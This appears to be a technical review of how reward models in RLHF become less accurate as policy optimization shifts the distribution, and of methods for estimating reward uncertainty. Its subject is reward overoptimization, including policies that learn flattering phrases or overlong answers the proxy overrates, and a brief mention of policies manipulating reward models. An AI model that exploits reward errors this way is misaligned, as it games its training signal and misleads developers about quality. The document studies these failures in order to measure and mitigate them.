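# Reward model uncertainty under the distribution shift caused by policy optimization

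## What feedback loop does RLHF create between a policy and its reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high predicted scores. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT in 2022, and it has since become a standard stage of chatbot training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, contrasts RLHF with training on mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. A program can't check helpfulness or tone in this way, so RLHF uses an estimate of human preference as the reward.

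Training a policy against a reward model changes the responses that the reward model has to score accurately. The reward model is trained on comparisons of responses the policy gave before this training, but the policy gives different responses afterwards. Many researchers add an uncertainty estimate to the reward model's scores so that they can limit optimization where the scores are doubtful. But the uncertainty estimate usually comes from the same comparisons, so the change in responses affects it too.

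### The pipeline

In RLHF, the language model is called the policy. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, usually a pretrained model that has been trained further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

For each prompt, the developers sample two responses from π₀ and ask a human rater which is better. Comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers, since most people can choose between two replies more readily than they can write a perfect one. The developers then fit a reward model with parameters φ, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives a single number, the score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

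P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A lead of zero means a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting finds the φ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser). The loss for a pair is about 0.05 if the winner leads by three points and about 3.05 if it trails by three.

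This formula depends only on the differences between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and uncertainty about a score matters only if it leaves us unsure how one response compares with another.

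The last step trains the policy π to maximize, on average over prompts,

(expected score of responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π/π₀). It measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety.

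The KL penalty's effect on the policy depends on its coefficient, β, which can be very small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference in reward raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to about 52.5%. They said the penalty might be unnecessary.

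For each prompt, the objective has an exact solution:

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₁). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π₁, so π₁ maximizes the objective.

π₁ is the reference policy π₀ with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses are equally likely under π₀ and their scores differ by one point, the odds between them become about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. The reweighting cannot produce a response that has zero probability under π₀, but this is hardly a restriction, since a language model gives every string of text some positive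 probability. Computing π₁ directly is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps, and a run of limited length may not reach π₁.

### Why this is not ordinary distribution shift

The reward model is fitted to comparisons of responses from the reference policy π₀, but training uses its scores on responses from the current policy. Collecting more comparisons from π₀ does not necessarily close this gap. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider the case of unlimited data, where the fitted φ is the best approximation to human preference over the reference policy's responses. Each later training step needs the best approximation over the current policy's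 responses. A φ that reproduced human preference exactly would be the best fit for both, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that generally no such φ exists. The fit therefore sacrifices accuracy where the data are thin, and more comparisons from π₀ only give a more precise estimate of the same imperfect φ.

The simplest case of such a mismatch is called covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, where the distribution of the label given the input stays the same and the new cases arrive independently of the training data. For example, a hospital might fit a diagnostic model on younger patients and then use it on older ones. The model may do badly on the older patients, but its errors don't affect which patients come to the hospital.

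RLHF breaks the independence condition. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the same structure in protein engineering. An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins, fits a regression model to the measurements, and uses the model to propose a new protein with high predicted fitness. The relationship between a protein and its fitness stays the same, but the choice of test protein now depends on the training data. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift. In RLHF, the developer corresponds to the engineer, the reward model to the regression model, and the trained policy's response to the proposed protein.

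The closed-form solution shows what the dependence does. Let u(x, y) be the true reward and e(x, y) = r(x, y) − u(x, y) the reward model's error. Then

π₁(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β) · exp(e(x, y)/β)

In RLHF, the reward model's errors affect the distribution of the new data, because the policy gives more probability to responses that the reward model overrates and less to those it underrates. Under ordinary covariate shift, errors on unfamiliar inputs may be large, but they have no particular reason to favor one direction.

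A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good. The reward model correctly gives a score of zero to 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, but gives a score of 2 to the remaining 0.1%, perhaps because they contain a flattering phrase. With β at 0.2, the reweighting multiplies the odds of a flattering response by e¹⁰, which raises the share of such responses from 0.1% to about 96%. The reward model's average error rises from 0.002 points to about 1.9. The KL divergence of this shift is only about 6.4 nats, far below the 100 nats that Bai and colleagues mention. In a test on held-out responses from π₀, the error would have appeared about once in a thousand responses, and an evaluator would have correctly concluded that the reward model was excellent on that distribution.

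The example doesn't show how fast quality declines in practice, because real reward models have many errors of different sizes and real policies also improve in ways that people value. Experiments have measured this effect, known as overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while human judgments of the responses stop improving or get worse.

### The loop and the distribution map

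Bai and colleagues thought that their reward models became unreliable at high scores because the data contained too few high-scoring responses. A policy trained for high scores readily produces such responses, so they proposed to train the best policy they could, have raters compare its responses, mix these comparisons with the old ones, fit a new reward model, train a new policy, and repeat the process indefinitely.

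*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents iterated RLHF as an algorithm. In each round, the latest policy produces pairs of responses, raters (or a large model in their place) label them, the developers fit a reward model, and PPO trains the next policy against it. The developers must decide whether to keep comparisons from earlier rounds, whether to combine the new reward model with older ones, and whether to restart the policy from π₀ or continue from the latest policy. Whatever they decide, the policy and the reward model shape each other's training. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the result as a dynamic system in which the policy's current behavior determines the distribution the reward model trains on next.

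*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) had already set out a theory of such loops. It begins with a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative because acting on them changes the data. Its main concept is the distribution map, D(φ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters φ. Each round of retraining deploys the current model, collects data from D(φ), and sets the next φ to the value with the lowest average loss on those data.

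Wolf and colleagues apply this to RLHF. They define D(φ) as the distribution of prompts and responses produced by training a policy against the reward model with parameters φ and then sampling from that policy. If training reached the exact optimum, sampling from D(φ) would mean drawing a prompt and then a response from π₁. Changing φ changes the reward model's scores, which changes the trained policy and therefore the data for the next reward model fit.

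The bank analogy is imperfect. The bank's interest rate changes whether a given applicant defaults, whereas training a policy changes which responses the raters see but, at least in the standard setup, not their opinion of any given pair. Perdomo and colleagues also require that the same model always produce the same distribution, no matter when it is deployed. Training that restarts from π₀ each time and runs for a fixed number of steps roughly satisfies this, apart from random variation between runs. If each round continues from the previous policy, the data depend on the whole history of the loop, and D(φ) is at best an approximation.

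A reward model is performatively stable if the retraining rule leaves it unchanged. Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable model depends partly on how much D(φ) changes when φ changes slightly.

### Ignorance and disagreement

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. The scores may be equal because a thousand raters judged similar pairs and split evenly, or they may be equal by accident because no rater has seen anything similar. A single score per response cannot distinguish these cases. For this reason, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model provides no estimate of uncertainty, and that one should estimate a distribution over rewards instead.

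Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limited number of comparisons, and more labels in the right place would reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of estimating this uncertainty, represents it as an interval around each score. More labels do not reduce disagreement among raters, but they give a better estimate of its size. Liu and colleagues attribute this disagreement to differences in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and they point to PRISM, a dataset for studying differences between people that contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Disagreement occurs even in a small group. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model of Bai and colleagues agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the hired raters.

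The usual form of the data makes the separation harder because, as Hahami and colleagues note, a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label, "first response better". The Bradley-Terry fit could still recover the difference from the frequencies if there were many independent votes on similar pairs, but much of that information is lost when each pair gets one vote and few pairs are similar.

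Epistemic uncertainty should rise as the policy moves away from the responses that the comparisons cover, so it could be used to detect when the reward model may be unreliable. A reward penalty for disagreement among raters would instead steer the policy away from contested answers, even when it is well known how raters split on them. That may or may not be desirable, but it does not protect against the reward model's errors.

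### Calibration, and on which responses

One tests stated probabilities by checking their calibration. A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs for which it predicts a 70% preference for one response, raters do prefer that response 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into bins B₁, …, B_M by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps with weights according to the number of cases:

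ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |observed frequency in Bₘ − average prediction in Bₘ|

Calibration matters for training as well as for reporting. *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software engineering agents, derives how a gap between the score and the true success rate biases the policy's gradient (the direction of each training step).

Both the definition and the formula average over cases, so the result depends on the distribution those cases come from. In the invented example, the reward model gives a flattering response an 88% chance of being preferred to an ordinary one, when the true figure is 50%. Such comparisons are rare among pairs from the reference policy, where the ECE is below 0.001. When each pair has one response from the trained policy and one from the reference policy, nearly every comparison is of this kind, and the ECE is about 0.36. When both responses come from the trained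 policy, the ECE is only about 0.03, because most pairs contain two flattering responses and the common error cancels. The ECE on fresh comparisons within the new policy's output can therefore be low even when the reward model overrates nearly all of that output.

Bai and colleagues found their reward models well calibrated and concluded that one could trust the scores "at least on-distribution with the training set", provided that the scores stayed within the range they had checked. But the models gave far too high a score to a fluent but subtly wrong response written by their own researchers, who suspected that this was because the training data contained only model-written text. The final reward model from their repeated rounds of training picked the raters' choice in 74% of test pairs from the original models, 70% of pairs from models that output the best of several samples, and 67% of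 pairs from the retrained policies. Part of this decline must come from the task, since two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, but the figures do not show how much.

Calibration can also be hard to measure after a distribution shift. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence, tested models trained on mathematics using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models answered only about 5% correctly, so the calibration figures rest on few correct answers. The questions in that test at least did not depend on the models' mistakes.

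Two questions remain for RLHF. The first is whether uncertainty estimates that seem reliable on the reference policy's responses are still reliable on the optimized policy's responses. The second is whether refitting the reward model on the new responses fixes the estimates, or whether the next policy exploits errors that refitting left or introduced.

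## How much does the reward model's error grow as the policy is optimized?

During training, a developer can track the proxy reward, the score the policy is trained to increase. Measuring the reward model's error also requires human judgments of many responses at many stages of training, and these are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

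### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used a policy to generate pairs of responses to the same prompts and always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized responses against a proxy and measured the gold reward of the results. In separate experiments, they varied the size of the proxy, the number of comparisons, the size of the policy and the strength of the KL penalty.

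The experiments used two optimization methods. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, with no KL penalty except in the experiments that tested the penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

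The plots show proxy and gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues shifted both scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means the responses score half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 by the same measure was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold reward than the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

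### The fitted curves

Two formulas fit the averages well, with positive coefficients a and b that differ between the two methods and between proxies:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). With the illustrative values a = 0.6 and b = 0.15, the gold reward peaks at 0.6 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to the best of about 150 responses. At 16 nats, the gold reward is back to zero, the same as for the initial policy.

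The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b · exp(a/b − 1). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the peak is at about 55 nats and the gold reward there is 0.74. Raising b to 0.125 moves the peak to about 16 nats and lowers the gold reward there to 0.51. To stop at the peak, a developer would need to know a and b quite accurately, but estimating them requires the gold reward, which isn't available in real training.

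Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

The reward model's average error on the optimized responses is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, though a straight line did not fit it closely. If it rises as s · d, the error is

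Best-of-n: (s − a) · d + b · d²

Reinforcement learning: (s − a) · d + b · d · log d

For best-of-n, the last term grows in proportion to the KL divergence itself. In the example above, with s equal to a, the proxy reward has risen by 1.2 at the peak, but the true reward has risen by only half that. For reinforcement learning, the error grows more slowly per nat, but it takes many more nats to reach the same proxy reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

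Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward started to fall later when policies were optimized against them. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped a great deal, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about as large.

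Gao and colleagues found that training runs with and without a KL penalty had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had an effect like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for a randomized form of best-of-n that favors high scores without always taking the highest. The bound has one term for the gain in true reward and another for the proxy's estimation error, and both grow as selection gets stronger. Stronger selection is better when the proxy is accurate, but the best strength is finite when it is not.

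### Replications since 2022

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With flipped labels and a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL coefficient β of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

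The largest gold model so far, with 70 billion parameters, is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward reached with any amount of optimization against a proxy grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

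The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to choose between them. A straight line in M explained 57%. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n up to n = 8,192, about 8 nats, and a reweighting of the same samples that approximates the exact solution π₁, but they did not train a policy.

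Direct preference methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), scores a response as β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) and fits the policy itself to the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

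For all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, did about as well. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Within a given model size, the implicit scores' accuracy in ranking the comparisons had no clear relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have used that accuracy to decide when to stop training. In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues also found that DPO got worse with longer training, using a gold model of 8 billion parameters as the judge.

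The evidence is thinner for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that judges each response against others to the same prompt. Ackermann and colleagues used it to train their 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose responses beat the reference summaries 65% of the time, up from 27.5% before training. This result is from the end of training, so it does not show whether the gold reward had peaked earlier. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, the training reward in a first GRPO run rose early and then collapsed, with rising KL divergence and extremely short answers. This differs from overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising. Setting a minimum answer length stabilized training. Neither study traces gold reward against KL divergence for GRPO.

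### Too few comparisons

Part of the error comes from limited data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons between the first two responses, with each preferred once, and none involving the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes DPO's loss. This includes a policy that gives them 50% each and one that gives them 1% each and the third response 98%. An ordinary reward model has the same problem, since the comparisons don't constrain the third response's score.

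Real reward models do generalize to unseen responses, but with errors. In the simplest model of this, which Gao and colleagues analyze, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected gold reward = proxy reward · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the proxy reward's error is noise, selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for that noise, so the gold reward is lower than the proxy reward. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward rises, so this kind of error cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

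Optimizing the policy can lower the expected gold reward if the reward model's noise is larger where data are scarce. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both are Gaussian with mean 0, and the gold reward has a variance of 1. In a well-covered region where the noise variance is 1/3, a response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1.5. In a region with few comparisons, where the noise variance is 3, a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of only 1. Optimizing the policy against the proxy reward favors the second response, although the first is probably better.

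A careful statistician would avoid this by shrinking the uncertain score. Aouad and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of responses suits a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the top one of about 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N), and a KL budget of K nats separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). Together,

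gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this model, optimizing beyond roughly log(pM) nats brings no further gain, but it need not lower the gold reward either. If the proxy reward is the average gold reward given the labels and a correct prior, its expected value equals the expected gold reward under every policy, so the gold reward levels off rather than falling. A shortage of data therefore limits what optimization can achieve, but the decline in the experiments also requires a reward model that gives unjustifiably high scores to responses about which the labels provide little information.

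### Misspecification

The other cause is the one that more comparisons from the reference policy cannot cure: no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues express the resulting mismatch as an inequality. Let L_π(φ) be the reward model's average loss on pairs of responses from a policy π, let φ₀ be the parameters that minimize L_π₀, and let φ_π be those that minimize L_π. By definition,

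L_π(φ₀) ≥ L_π(φ_π)

With unlimited labels on responses from π₀, the reward model's parameters converge to φ₀ rather than φ_π, so they are an inconsistent estimate of φ_π. The direction of each policy update depends on the reward model, so the estimated direction is generally inconsistent too. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training steps.

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so it doesn't show that the harm is large. An invented example shows that it can be. Suppose quality depends only on length, and responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words have true rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The reward model can only give a score of w points per hundred words. The reference policy nearly always writes 100 or 200 words. Raters prefer the 200-word response to the 100-word one 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a lead of one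 point, so the best fit is w = 1. This reward model is essentially perfect on the reference policy's responses.

A policy trained on this reward model learns to write responses of 300 or 400 words. Raters prefer the shorter of these 73% of the time, so the best fit is now w = −1. On pairs of a 300-word and a 400-word response, the old reward model, with w = 1, has an average loss of 1.04, compared with 0.58 for the best fit and 0.69 for guessing at random. No number of comparisons between 100-word and 200-word responses would reveal this error.

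Ackermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a wavy reward function over two dimensions and a reward model with only four hidden units, too few to fit the waves. As the policy changed, the reward model quickly became less accurate at ranking pairs from the current policy, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. They propose reweighting the old comparisons to approximate fitting the reward model to comparisons from the new policy.

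### Which cause an uncertainty estimate can detect

In principle, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can detect a shortage of data. In the example with three responses, reward models that fit the comparisons equally well can give the third response very different scores. Comparing several such models would reveal the disagreement.

In the length example, a million comparisons between 100-word and 200-word responses give a usual 95% interval for w of 1 ± 0.004. The same interval applies to the predicted lead of a 400-word response over a 300-word one, but the true lead is −1. The interval therefore reflects almost none of the error, and more labels of the same kind would only narrow it around 1.

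But whether an error counts as misspecification depends on the family of models. If the developer replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, many curves could fit the same comparisons but give different scores at 300 and 400 words, so a good uncertainty estimate would be high there. An uncertainty estimate can reveal an error only if it takes into account another model that fits the old data about as well but scores the new responses differently. Large neural networks are flexible enough to represent many such alternatives, but training may produce similar models every time.

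The experiments don't cleanly separate the causes. Gao and colleagues' proxies improved with more parameters, as expected if small models were misspecified, but they also improved with more data. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If misspecification set a firm limit, the peak gold reward should stop rising at some number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues saw no clear sign of this up to 300,000 comparisons, but a curve that grows as slowly as √(log M) would be hard to tell from one approaching a limit.

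### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is a reward model trained on a limited set of human comparisons, so its reward may also become unreliable when the policy's text moves far from the text it was trained on. If both models overrate long answers, for instance, the gold reward will keep rising while people grow less satisfied, and the measured error will be too small. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both the proxy and the gold model, and they cite correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real training. Their design also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

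The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and no policy had more than 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

A gold model also represents a single, fixed set of preferences, whereas human raters typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Random label flips imitate the rate of this disagreement but not its structure. They average out over many labels, but a consistent preference among a group of raters, such as for brief answers, does not. When groups of raters differ in this way, there may be no single true reward against which to measure error.

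Results with human judges support the general pattern but not the particular curves. Coste and colleagues list three projects with human feedback, from 2019, 2020 and 2023, that reported overoptimization, but call this kind of evidence anecdotal. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which their optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Bai and colleagues measured falling agreement between their reward model and raters, which may also reflect a growing error. But they had refitted the model on newer responses, so their figures do not show how far agreement would have fallen with a fixed model. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still listed human preferences and actual policy training among the tests that their scaling law needs.

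## How is reward uncertainty estimated, and on what data have the estimates been checked?

Many versions of a large reward model fit the same comparisons, far too many to examine them all. Each method of estimating uncertainty therefore uses only a small set of these versions and can't detect an error that they all share.

### Ensembles and dropout

The most common method trains K reward models and computes, for each response,

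r̄(x, y) = (1/K) · Σₖ rₖ(x, y)

u(x, y) = √(Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1))

Several reward models score the same response, and the standard deviation of their scores around the average is the uncertainty. To make the models differ, Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also trained each model on its own random half of the comparisons.

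Training several full models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests two kinds of ensemble that need less. One keeps a single language model fixed and trains 20 small networks, called heads, on its embedding (the list of numbers its last layer produces for a prompt and response). The other trains eight LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the layers of a shared model. Heads can differ only in how they turn the embedding into a score. If the fixed model represents a sound argument and a subtly flawed one by nearly the same numbers, every head will give them nearly the same score, and the standard deviation across heads won't reveal the problem. Adapters can change the representation, but they all start from the same pretrained model.

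Ensembles can also show disagreement where there is none. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so two models can agree on every comparison while one scores every response 3 points higher. The standard deviation of their scores would then be about 2.1 for every response. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls the average of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Another term keeps each head close to its own random starting weights, which preserves some variety among the heads.

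Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from one trained model. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's values to zero, usually only during training. For Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves it on after training, scores each response many times and uses the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* does this with a model trained by DPO, using 20 random masks on the embedding just before the layer that predicts the next word. The estimate is high when a score depends heavily on a few features. But the developer chooses the dropout rate, and the method doesn't lower it as more comparisons are added, so the estimate depends only loosely on the amount of data.

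### The Bayesian linear head

With a fixed embedding z and a linear head, the score is θᵀz, and one can calculate the uncertainty about θ directly. The method starts from a Gaussian prior on θ with mean zero and precision ρ (the inverse of the variance). After fitting, it approximates the remaining uncertainty by a Gaussian centered on the fitted θ, with covariance H⁻¹. This is the Laplace approximation:

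H = ρI + Σ p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. H measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves in each direction. If many pairs differ in some feature, H is large in that feature's direction and the feature adds little uncertainty. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so updating H as comparisons arrive takes less computation. Since this factor is at most 0.25, leaving it out cuts the estimate by at least half, apart from the prior's contribution.

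This formula produces the misleadingly narrow interval in the earlier example about response length. A million comparisons make H about 197,000, so the uncertainty about the points per hundred words is only 1/√197,000, or about 0.002. The interval is misleading because the method varies only θ, and the score is a straight line in length for every value of θ.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter, which widens the set of alternative reward models considered and gives each score a Gaussian distribution. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates uncertainty only for a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and uses it to choose which comparisons to request. Both methods calculate uncertainty after ordinary training, so a developer can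 add them to an existing reward model.

H is computed from differences between responses. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula, but its matrix M adds up the embeddings of single responses. This matters if, for example, half the pairs contain two formal responses and the other half two informal ones. These comparisons provide no evidence about whether people prefer formality. H has no data in the formality direction, so the uncertainty stays high. M contains many responses of both kinds, so the uncertainty is low and would stay low even if a policy drifted toward formality.

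Zhang and colleagues justify their estimate with a theorem for infinitely wide networks, which bounds the error by a multiple of √(zᵀM⁻¹z) plus a constant. They drop the constant because it does not change how responses rank by uncertainty. But the constant represents the error that even the best linear head would make, and in a real network that error could well be larger for optimized responses than for ordinary ones.

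### Models that predict a distribution

Some reward models output a spread along with the score. In the model of Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, each response has a Gaussian reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring the first response is the usual Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both Gaussians:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = E[sigmoid(d)], where d is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

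Training lowers σ where the model predicts the recorded choice correctly and raises it where the model is wrong, because a larger σ pulls the predicted probability toward 50%.

*RewardUQ* classes this σ as noise in the reward, not as uncertainty from limited data. σ can stay high even with a million similar pairs if raters split evenly on them. For a response unlike anything raters have seen, σ is as much an extrapolation as μ. The labels also identify σ only weakly. A 3-point lead in μ with a combined standard deviation of 1.8 gives about an 88% preference, and so does a 2-point lead with no spread.

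Sun and colleagues do not use σ by itself as the uncertainty, because a given spread matters less when the means are far apart. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its score distribution and those of many other responses. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are 4 points apart. This measure is awkward for RLHF because a response that scores far above the others counts as more certain, even if its high score is a mistake.

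Quantile models do not assume a Gaussian distribution. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) estimates several quantiles of the reward, and a developer can then train the policy on a low quantile. The usual loss is the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, it adds 0.9 for each point by which a rating exceeds the estimate and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings lie below the estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the median as the score and the width of an interval between quantiles as the uncertainty, after a conformal step that adjusts the intervals on held-out data. Quantiles can show that one group of raters loves an answer and another hates it, which a mean and variance would obscure. But they describe the spread of the ratings, and they are poorly estimated where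 ratings are scarce.

### From an estimate to a penalty

To discourage a policy from producing uncertain responses, a developer can lower their scores. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining an ensemble's scores:

- Mean: r̄
- Worst case: the lowest score from any model
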